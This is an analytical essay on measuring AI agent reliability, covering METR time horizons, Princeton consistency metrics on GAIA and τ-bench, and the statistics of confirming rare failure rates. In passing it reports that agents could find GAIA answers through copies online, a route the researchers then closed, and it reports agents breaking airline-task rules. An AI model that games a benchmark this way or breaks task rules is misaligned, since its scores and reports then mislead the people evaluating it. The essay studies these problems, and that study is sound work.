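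Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model. He agreed that the horizon should describe a random task, but his 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were much shorter than METR's. Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times METR had only estimated. Someone had told him that only about 60% of such estimates fell within a factor of three of the measured times, and he thought only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured times. Moss's model treats errors in these estimates as real differences in difficulty, which shortens the random-task horizon. Barry separated the two kinds of task and calculated horizons using only those with measured times. Moss accepted that this could explain the gap, and added that any estimate of the 80% horizon from the public data would depend heavily on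 prior assumptions.

Barry's explanation seems plausible, and it makes a tenfold overstatement unlikely. But the dispute leaves the 80% horizon very uncertain. For one late-2025 model, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes and Moss's random-task figure was 5 minutes. If Barry's figure was about twice METR's, the highest estimate is about 17 times the lowest, a difference of about four doublings. The three analysts used largely the same test results, and an 80% success rate is far below what unattended work requires.

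### Whether growth stays exponential

A constant doubling time is a further assumption. Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. In the linear version, ability rises steadily and horizons grow exponentially. The quadratic version accelerates, the power-law version can speed up or slow down, and the saturating version levels off. All four fitted METR's 1.1 data about equally well, but their forecasts were far apart. The saturating version almost never reaches a one-month horizon. The others give these average dates:

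| Growth of ability | One month, 50% success | One month, 80% of typical tasks | One month, 80% of random tasks | 125 years, 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 | Feb 2029 | Oct 2030 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Feb 2028 | Jan 2029 | Dec 2029 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | Apr 2028 | June 2029 | June 2030 |

(Moss included 125 years because it is a possible threshold for automated coding in the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI timelines.)

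Moss says the choice between typical and random tasks changes the dates by no more than about a year, but in his linear version it delays the one-month horizon by 20 months. That version also puts 80% success on random tasks 25 months after 50% success. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, Ord's rule allows about 26 months to get from 50% to 99%. If Moss is right about how much difficulty varies, agents will take about as long to get from 50% to 80% as Ord's rule allows for getting from 50% to 99%.

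Kwa objected that METR has results back to 2019, and that the accelerating and saturating curves would probably fit the early models badly. He expected the linear version and a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the whole period. Moss then refitted all four curves to the full data. They still scored about equally, although the older models introduced a kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

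METR had earlier fitted different curves to the time horizon itself, using models released from 2019 to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR has seen no sign of growth slowing, but points out that an S-curve looks exponential at the start, so small differences in the data could enormously change the estimate of the curve's ceiling.

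Some forecasters expect time horizons to double faster over time because a general AI that could work as long as needed would have an infinite horizon. METR considers this a good argument, but notes that the AI Futures Project's model is highly sensitive to how quickly the doublings speed up. Changing this setting moves the arrival of the model's automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for estimating it.

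### What measuring 99% would take

A direct measurement would remove the need for a lag rule, but METR estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail only about three of the tasks in a band. Even if each band spanned a factor of ten, covering task lengths from one second to 30 hours would take five bands and about 1,500 tasks, more than six times as many as the 1.1 suite has.

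The tasks would need to be diverse because rare failures may come from unusual situations. An agent could succeed at three hundred versions of the same file-editing job and still fail at a different kind of request in use.

The new tasks would also have to be very short. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated 99% horizon is about 10 minutes under a constant-hazard curve but about 37 seconds under a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6, so it isn't clear how long most of the new tasks should be. METR adds that very short tasks are harder to design and that reliable human times for them are harder to get.

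Label noise, meaning tasks that are broken or wrongly graded, also makes horizons at high reliability hard to measure, though a few such tasks hardly affect the 50% horizon. If 2% of the tasks at every length are impossible to pass, a perfect agent scores 98%. METR points out that it would then estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. Measuring a 99% horizon therefore requires the share of bad tasks to be far below 1%, and a 99.9% horizon requires a share about ten times lower still.

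How runs are scored can affect a time horizon as much as the choice of tasks. In June 2026, METR published a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that was 11.3 hours under one way of scoring and more than 270 hours under another, for the same agent and the same attempts. The higher figure is about 24 times the lower, a difference of four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. It is also nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so it comes from extending the curve far beyond any task the agent attempted. Once an agent passes nearly every task, each disputed run has a large effect on where the curve crosses 50%. METR warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

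The choice of tasks can change the measured time horizon even when no one disputes the scoring. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7, although Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them. The drop came almost entirely from a few research tasks that the model did especially well. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of its statistical choices.

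The differences are larger outside software. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that depends on reading the screen. That is five to seven doublings, so moving an agent from coding to clicking through web pages could shorten its horizon about as much as Ord's rule predicts for raising the required success rate from 50% to 99%. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the model's success rate. Price should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs, so longer jobs on that benchmark may not be harder for the agent, in which case a time horizon would mean little.

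### Forecasts of the 80% horizon and what followed

The 80% horizon has nonetheless become a common target for forecasts. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by members of the AI Futures Project, included a chart of it. When METR reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5 that August, a commenter noted that the chart's accelerating line reached four hours by the end of the year. He did not see how any model could have a horizon eight times as long as GPT-5's by then.

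He was right about 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite. But Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* shows METR's chart reaching four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, so the accelerating line was only a few months early. In December, the forecast would have seemed wrong by a factor of nine. Part of the jump from 27 minutes to four hours probably reflects how unstable the 80% figure is, since METR changed its suite and corrected its curve-fitting in between.

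Naam mainly objects that we can learn little about real work from the chart. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks and 9 minutes for Google's, using figures the companies released on their own staff's use of agents. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted it for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. He estimates that benchmark trends imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

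Some of that gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to a project. Naam reports that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume such an expert, the gap shrinks from a factor of 33 or 41 to three or four. With a four-month doubling time, success on real tasks would still trail the benchmark by six to eight months.

Naam also argues the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks lengthened much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark trends predicted. Progress looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, agents' estimated success without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight hours. The odds of success roughly tripled in seven months. If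 the success curve has a slope of 1, the horizon also tripled, doubling every four to five months, which is close to METR's rate.

If both readings are right, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks has kept up with the benchmark trend while the 80% horizon has fallen behind, contrary to the lag rule. This is only suggestive, because the period is short and the horizons were calculated differently. The mix of tasks could also explain the gap. OpenAI found that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run and serve models. When success rates vary this much, the average can rise quickly as agents improve at tasks of middling difficulty, but it cannot reach 80% until they can also do most of the hard ones.

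## Whether agents become more consistent as they become more accurate

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails at the same tasks every time. Suppose two hypothetical agents both complete 90% of their tasks. The first has a 90% chance of succeeding each time it attempts any task, while the second always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. If each agent attempts a randomly chosen task eight times, the first has a 43% chance of succeeding every time (0.9⁸), and the second has a 90% chance.

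Those two figures are values of pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of *k* attempts. The related measure pass@k is the chance that it succeeds at least once. With eight attempts, pass@k is almost 100% for the erratic agent and still 90% for the steady one. pass@k suits work in which somebody can recognise a good attempt, such as code with a thorough set of tests. If an agent gets the same refund request from hundreds of customers and must handle it correctly each time, pass^k is the better measure. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting success over all *k* attempts, because average accuracy measures only a system's capability.

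A company can work around the steady agent's failures by sending those tasks to a person, but it can't do that with the erratic agent because that agent may fail a job the day after passing it in a test.

### How the Princeton group measured consistency

In the June 2026 version of their paper, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over about two years by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and code, each with one correct answer. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. The group used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

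The paper describes five runs of each task under identical conditions. The group also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. After each task, it asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The results feed into twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions and cost across repeated runs |
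| Robustness | Accuracy with and without tool faults, format changes and rewording |
| Predictability | Confidence and success on average (calibration), confidence on right and wrong answers (discrimination), and both together (Brier score) |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score is a plain average of the first three dimensions.

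Outcome consistency is the metric closest to pass^k. Each task scores (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs the agent passes, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run passes or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half pass. The steady agent scores 1. The erratic agent's true score is 0.64, but five runs per task would give about 0.71 on average. It would pass all five runs on 59% of the tasks and score 1 on those.

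The February preprint used a faulty formula, as Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains. With five runs, the formula gave −0.25 for any task with mixed results, and the Princeton group replaced that with zero. A task that an agent passed four times out of five therefore scored the same as one it passed twice. The correct scores were 0.36 and 0.04. The group fixed the formula and closed three routes by which agents could find GAIA's answers, including copies online. After these changes and the addition of several newer models, it still found that reliability was improving more slowly than accuracy.

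### What improved over two years

Across both benchmarks, the least accurate agent on the tracker averaged 16.7% for accuracy and 0.69 for overall reliability, while the most accurate averaged 80.0% and 0.85. Reliability looks nearly flat beside accuracy partly because even a very weak agent has a high reliability score. The most accurate agent was about half as far from perfect reliability as the least accurate agent, and about a quarter as far from perfect accuracy. Reliability still lags accuracy on this measure, but by less.

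Calibration and rule-following improved most. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give scores for models released in March 2024, December 2025 and April 2026, respectively. The average gap between stated confidence and success rate fell from 67 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku to 27 for GPT-5.2 and 11 for GPT-5.5. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 5% and GPT-5.5 in 6%.

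The violations became much rarer, but their average severity fell only slightly. The group weights a low-severity violation at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and a high one at 1. The average weight was 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.63 for GPT-5.2 and 0.60 for GPT-5.5, although the figures for the two GPT models are based on only a handful of violations.

Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. A discrimination score is the chance that an agent reports more confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so 50% is no better than guessing. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 72%. Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the tracker's page for GAIA, lists a discrimination score of only 57% for the most accurate agent, while most of the others scored between 71% and 80%. The most accurate agent answers 79% of the questions correctly, but its confidence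 gives a user little idea which answers to check.

Most agents coped well with tool faults, but the test was mild. The test program injected a fault into 20% of tool calls. In the published pseudocode, it then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so the agent would see an error in only about 2% of calls. Rewording did more damage. On GAIA, accuracy barely changed for some agents but fell by up to a third for others. The rewordings kept all the information but imitated hurried typing, with abbreviations and missing capitals.

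Outcome consistency changed least. On τ-bench, it was 0.76 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.79 for GPT-5.2 and 0.83 for GPT-5.5. On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled from 33.2% for GPT-5.2 to 62.8% for GPT-5.5, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. The GPT-5.5 consistency figure is the one in the GAIA table that corresponds to the accuracy on Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model, and GPT-5.2 is identified from the tracker's combined averages.

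Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench makes consistent behavior easier because it gives the agent a limited set of actions. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start with a different web search and reach a different result. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

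### What a flat consistency score can hide

An agent that fails a task on every run scores as high on outcome consistency as one that succeeds on every run. On GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) both scored 0.84.

The τ-bench scores are detailed enough to work out how many tasks each model passed every time. To three decimal places, they match 26 tasks with three runs each, rather than the five runs that the paper describes. On that assumption, the tasks divide as follows:

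| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Passed every run | Mixed results | Failed every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 |

The number of tasks with mixed results fell only from seven to five, so the consistency score hardly rose. But the number of tasks that a model passed every time rose from at most three to 18 or 19. Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on most of the tasks it passed at least once, compared with about a third for GPT-5.2 and about a fifth for GPT-5.5. A customer would see this as a large gain in consistency.

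The GAIA scores also allow an estimate of how often a second run would repeat a success. If an agent has accuracy *a* and consistency *C* over *K* runs, a success fails to repeat with probability of about

(1 − *C*) / (4*a*) × *K* / (*K* − 1)

GPT-5.2 would repeat between 52% and 61% of its successes on GAIA, and GPT-5.5 between 76% and 80%, whether *K* is three or five. Successes therefore became more repeatable even where the consistency score stayed flat. GPT-5.5 was still far from consistent, with mixed results on at least two-fifths of the GAIA tasks.

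These figures describe a few models from two companies, and 26 tasks is a very small sample. One extra task with mixed results lowers the τ-bench score by 0.034, the whole difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The table is stronger evidence of the large change since Claude 3 Haiku than of a trend among recent models.

### How much the results depend on the setup

Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, so that higher accuracy wouldn't automatically raise reliability. The corrected consistency formula is not fully independent, because an agent with accuracy *a* can't score below (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. The erratic agent therefore has the lowest consistency possible at 90% accuracy.

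Predictability also depends on accuracy. The tracker measures it with the Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that always states its true success rate as its confidence, but cannot tell which answers are wrong, scores 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%. The group accepts that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but considers this irrelevant in practice because current agents are far from perfect.

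The group also used only one setup of the software around the models for each benchmark, and warns that other setups could give quite different results. It ran OpenAI's models through the older of the company's two programming interfaces, which may have affected their scores. On *ExeWorldBench*, how much the same model's performance declined on long tasks depended heavily on the tool it ran in.

The group set temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero where it could. Outputs can still vary slightly at that setting, for example because a busy server processes requests in different batches. Users who choose a higher temperature to get better answers may see less consistency than the paper reports. Reasoning models don't allow users to change the temperature, so the group left them at their default settings. Comparisons between older models and newer reasoning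 models therefore reflect differences in both ability and randomness.

The safety scores come from GPT-4o, which read records of the runs and judged the violations and their severity. A reviewer of the February preprint, writing on the preprint review site PREreview, objected that nobody had established how reliable GPT-4o was as a judge. The reviewer also questioned the equal weights, since a bank would care more about rule violations than about variable costs, and asked whether correlated metrics counted the same property twice. GPT-4o's mistakes don't affect the finding that reliability lags behind accuracy, because the overall score excludes safety, but the choice of weights could affect it.

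Label noise can make an agent look more consistent than it is, because failing a broken task every time counts as perfect consistency. It can also make an agent look overconfident, because an agent that solves a broken task and reports high confidence is still marked wrong. The group found that almost every agent scored better on predictability and safety on the 26 sound airline tasks than on all 50, but consistency did not reliably improve.

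### A straight line to full reliability

In February 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *New Paper* that if their linear trend continued, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They reject this forecast because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. Going from 99% to 99.9% would then take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%.

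Suppose a reliability score rises from 0.70 to 0.80 in two years. If it keeps rising at the same rate, it reaches 1.00 four years later. If instead the shortfall from 1.00 keeps shrinking by a third every two years, as it did from 0.30 to 0.20, the score reaches 0.99 after about 15 more years and 0.999 after about 26. Two measurements aren't enough to distinguish these forecasts, and neither is a longer series if the scores are noisy and cover a narrow range.

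A deeper problem is that the overall score averages properties such as the cost of repeated runs and the effect of rewording, so a score of 0.99 would not mean one failure in 100 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues instead use accuracy to describe what unattended work requires. They think an agent in a high-stakes setting needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of its remaining failures stops mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level.

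### Whether each nine takes the same effort

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI work at Tesla, has similarly said, based on his experience with self-driving cars, that each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. The Princeton group presents its version as an expectation and gives no measurements of effort.

The time-horizon curves offer some indirect support, since each further nine takes about the same number of doublings under all four. However, this pattern holds only at success rates that nobody has measured. Even if each nine took the same effort, the nines would arrive faster and faster if developers put more people and computing power into the problem each year.

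The work needed to add each extra nine of reliability depends partly on whether an agent is erratic or steady. If a perfect check can recognise a successful attempt and failed attempts do no damage, the erratic agent succeeds 90% of the time with one attempt, 99% with up to two and 99.9% with up to three. Each extra nine takes only one more attempt.

An agent that fails the same tasks every time gains nothing from trying again. Developers have to find and fix the causes of its failures, and the effort depends on how many causes there are. If one cause accounts for nine-tenths of the failures, fixing it raises the agent's success rate from 90% to 99%. If the remaining failures come from 100 equally rare causes, reaching 99.9% takes another 90 fixes. Each further tenfold reduction in failures could then be much harder than the last, unless a better model removes many causes at once. Rabanser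 and colleagues consider it an open question whether general methods such as more computing time and reinforcement learning will do this, or whether developers will have to improve each aspect of reliability separately.

Real agents fail some tasks only some of the time and others every time. GPT-5.5 passed 79.5% of its τ-bench runs and, if each task was run three times, passed 23 or 24 of the 26 tasks at least once. Always selecting a successful attempt when there was one would raise its success rate to about 90%, leaving two or three tasks that it failed every time. Running several copies of the model may not help with those tasks, since Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which copies of the same model tended to fail together.

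Companies also lack a perfect check for most work. An agent's own confidence is an imperfect substitute, since the best discrimination score on GAIA was 80%. In customer service, a failed attempt may already have sent a refund to the wrong person, and a second attempt would not recover the money.

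## How much testing a rare failure requires

A bank that lets an agent send payments unattended might tolerate one wrong payment in 100,000. A few hundred test payments can't show that the agent is that reliable, because even an agent that got one payment in 1,000 wrong would usually complete them all without a mistake.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails each task with probability *p*, independently of the other tasks. Its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can reject, at 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The upper bound is the value that makes it exactly 5% likely:

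(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 tasks without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, which is why METR also estimated that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 tasks per band.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tasks, 95% confidence | Clean tasks, 99% confidence | Tasks if one fails, 95% confidence |
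|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | about 474,000 |

Many AI tests are too small to meet the requirements in the lower rows. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight sets of prompts that try to elicit harmful answers. Seven have at least the 299 prompts that the first row requires, but the largest has only 2,100. A model that gives no harmful answers on that set could still have a harmful-answer rate as high as one in 701 prompts. On a set of 313, a model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts would give no harmful answers 73% of the time.

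A single failure raises the required number of tasks by more than half. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control policies, suggests adding trials only while the early results leave a realistic chance of passing. This saves effort but requires a stricter bound, because the agent gets a second opportunity to pass. If a tester runs 299 tasks and extends the test to 473 after exactly one failure, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

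A percentage alone is not enough to calculate a bound on the failure rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a 0% reported without a denominator or rounding rule may not mean zero failures. It could mean none out of 50, or four out of 1,000, which rounds to 0%.

### Aircraft and cars

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test flight software directly. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Producing one failure would take more than a million years of testing with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Distinguishing this system from one that fails ten times as often, with small chances of error either way, would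 take three failures, or 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could extrapolate from the improvement they see as they remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the flight target after 23 fixes. But engineers would have to see each bug cause a failure before they could fix it, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. A new AI model may remove failures that nobody has seen, but its developer still has to count failures to confirm this.

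Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes about 1.3 years. Developers can similarly speed up agent testing by running thousands of copies at once. However, someone must also decide whether each result is right, and Butler and Finelli note that this can take much longer than producing it.

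The benchmark for cars is far less demanding. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, used the formula behind the rule of three to calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match this rate. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

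### What a clean record predicts

A company usually cares more about whether its agent will keep working than about an upper bound on its failure rate. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the probability that a system that has not yet failed will continue to run without failure.

Let λ be the failure rate per hour. If it is constant, the chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is exp(−λ*t*). Littlewood and Strigini start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of λ as equally plausible before the test. By Bayes' theorem, *t* clean hours make each value plausible in proportion to exp(−λ*t*), and scaling the total probability to 1 gives a density of *t* exp(−λ*t*). The chance of surviving another *u* hours is the average of exp(−λ*u*) over this density:

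∫ exp(−λ*u*) × *t* exp(−λ*t*) dλ = *t* / (*t* + *u*), with λ running from 0 to infinity

When *u* equals *t*, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failure has even odds of another clean year. A 90% chance of a clean year requires nine clean years first, and a 99% chance requires 99. The same density puts λ below 3/*t* with 95% probability, which matches the bound from the rule of three.

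Littlewood and Strigini admit that the uniform prior is unrealistic, and also consider an observer with good reason for confidence. Suppose this observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the system has a 50% chance of running for a million more. In one of their examples, the observer had to believe before the test that the chance of surviving a million hours was already 46%, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

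### From a rate to a trend

Forecasters also need to know whether the failure rate is falling, which takes more data than estimating the rate itself. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars with a death rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive 11 billion miles to demonstrate the difference, 40 times the distance in their failure-free case. They treated the human rate as known exactly, but a company comparing two models usually has to estimate both rates.

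Suppose an old model fails once in 10,000 tasks and a new model fails half as often. Both attempt the same number of tasks, and the old model fails *x*₁ times while the new one fails *x*₂ times. If failures are rare and independent, the variance of ln(*x*₁/*x*₂) is about 1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂. When *x*₁ is twice *x*₂, the variance is about 1.5/*x*₂.

The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The true difference, ln 2, must then be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

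0.693 = 2.80 × √(1.5/*x*₂), so *x*₂ = 1.5 × (2.80/0.693)² ≈ 24.5

The comparison therefore needs about 49 failures from the old model and 24 from the new. If the old model fails once in 10,000 tasks, each model must attempt about 490,000 tasks. Raising the power to 90% increases that to about 660,000 per model. At the original power, detecting a 20% improvement instead of a 50% one would take about 3.5 million tasks per model.

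If the company ran only 100,000 tasks on each model, it would expect ten failures from the old model and five from the new. It would detect the improvement about a quarter of the time, and the better model would have a 12% chance of failing at least as often as the worse one. If years of use had already established the old rate exactly, about 250,000 tasks with the new model would be enough.

A company that runs 100,000 agent tasks a day could collect 490,000 in five days. But for failures that occur once in a million tasks, it would need to run each model for about 16 months. At the recent rate, METR's horizons would double four times in that period. Each time the failure rate halves, confirming the next halving takes twice as many tasks.

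Testers also have to recognise the failures. An automatic grader that wrongly flags one good result in 1,000 would raise about 490 false alarms for each model, far more than the 49 or 24 real failures. People would therefore have to check every flagged result.

### Why agents are harder to test

These calculations assume that trials are independent. If a tester runs 100 tasks 30 times each without a failure, the rule of three seems to put the failure rate below 0.1%. But if the agent always gets the same result on the same task, the tester has only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%. Real agents fall between these two cases. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* notes that one result from OpenAI comes from repeated runs of a single task, while one from Anthropic counts tasks with 30 attempts at each, so neither number can go directly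 into a formula for independent trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives bounds for agents on multi-step tasks, also warns that its bounds depend on assumptions that an audit doesn't test.

Because customers who use the same model are exposed to the same flaws, a change to a popular website could make an agent fail in thousands of accounts in one afternoon. Suppose an agent's failures come in bursts of 1,000, with one burst per 10 million tasks on average. Its long-run failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but a company that observes 490,000 tasks has a 95% chance of seeing no failures. Using the rule of three, the company would then conclude that the rate is below about 1 in 160,000. For less extreme cases, Pan and colleagues recommend increasing the estimate of random variation to match the clustering in the record. If the variance of the failure counts is twice what it would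 be with independent failures, the comparison of the two models needs twice as many tasks.

Frequent updates leave little time to collect evidence on any one version. If the company with 100,000 tasks a day updates its agent every month, each version completes about 3 million tasks. Even a month without a failure can show only that the failure rate is below one in a million, and ten years without a failure don't improve that bound for the current version unless the company assumes that successive versions are alike. Littlewood and Strigini examined such an assumption for software. If nothing is known beforehand about how often a development method succeeds, and it has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, they put the chance that it succeeds next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten updates that all met the target, the next one would still have a 1 in 12 chance of missing it. They also warn that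 there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability.

The mix of tasks can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose an agent passes 3,000 test tasks, of which 30 are refunds in a foreign currency. The upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1% for all tasks together but nearly 10% for those refunds. If the refunds grow from 1% of the work to 20%, the agent could fail on almost 2% of its tasks and still be consistent with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to measure the demands of one software environment so as to predict reliability in another.

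### Evidence from before the test

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use earlier evidence without inventing a complete prior. The assessor states one belief that the evidence supports, such as a probability θ that the system has no flaw that could cause the failure. The rest of the probability goes wherever it makes the prediction worst. If a flawed system would fail at rate λ, the chance of another *t* clean hours after the first *t* is

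[θ + (1 − θ) exp(−2λ*t*)] / [θ + (1 − θ) exp(−λ*t*)]

The assessor uses the λ that minimizes the chance of another *t* clean hours. When θ is 50%, this worst rate is about 0.9 failures per *t* hours, low enough for the system to have survived the test by luck and high enough for it to fail soon. The chance is still at least 83%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. The minimum rises to 97% when θ is 90% and falls to 48% when θ is 10%.

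The gain mostly disappears over longer periods. If θ is 50% and the company wants to predict a period 1,000 times as long as the test, the minimum is barely above 50%, so the forecast again depends almost entirely on the belief. It would also be hard to justify believing that an agent has no flaws. The assessor would instead have to claim that its failure rate is probably below some small value. The assessor might base that claim on earlier versions that stayed below the value, but the argument would again depend on how similar the versions are.

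Near misses also provide evidence, and they are more common than harmful failures. Reported road injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so counting injuries instead reduces Kalra and Paddock's requirement from 275 million failure-free miles to 3.9 million, or two months of driving for the same fleet. A company whose reviewers catch 90% of an agent's errors could count all the errors instead of only the uncaught ones, and detect a halving of the error rate with a tenth as many tasks. But near misses are a reliable measure of the trend in harm only while their ratio to harmful failures stays constant. That ratio changes if a new model makes fewer glaring errors but just as many subtle ones.

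### Independent safeguards

Testing a safeguard separately can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one task in 1,000, and a separate checker misses one error in 100. If the checker's misses are independent of the agent's errors, an error gets through in one task in 100,000. Supporting that figure by testing the whole system would take about 300,000 clean tasks. Testing the parts separately would take about 3,000 clean tasks for the agent and 300 planted errors, all caught by the checker.

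However, multiplying the rates only works if the checker is no more likely to miss the agent's errors than other errors. Suppose the agent's errors occur mostly on confusing tasks, where the checker misses half of them. An error then gets through once in 2,000 tasks, 50 times the rate calculated by multiplying.

Software engineers ran into this problem when they had separate teams write versions of the same program and combined the outputs by vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a version is more likely to fail where another has failed, even if the teams never communicate. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still find clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity*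 that diverse versions are somewhat more reliable than a single one.

Showing that safeguards fail independently can take as much testing as the safeguards were supposed to save. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of more than 300.

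A simpler kind of safeguard may avoid this. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* relies on a system's design to justify the multiplication. A complex system runs alongside one simple enough that it may have no flaws, and the assessor multiplies the first system's failure rate by the probability that the second is flawed. For an agent, the simple system might be a few lines of code that block any payment above $500. If the agent attempts an excessive payment once in 1,000 tasks and engineers put the chance of a bug in the limit at 1%, the combined figure is one in 100,000. The 1% is a judgement about the code, and it doesn't cover failures that the limit isn't meant to stop, such as a wrong payment of $400.

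### The exposure that agents generate

Agents have a large advantage over aircraft and test cars because they do far more work. Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of a flight system to be tested at once, whereas a popular agent may run in many thousands of copies. In three days, the company with 100,000 tasks a day could collect the 300,000 clean tasks in the last row of the table. If all of a model's users together ran 100 million tasks a day, they would need a month to complete the 3 billion tasks that a one-in-a-billion bound requires.

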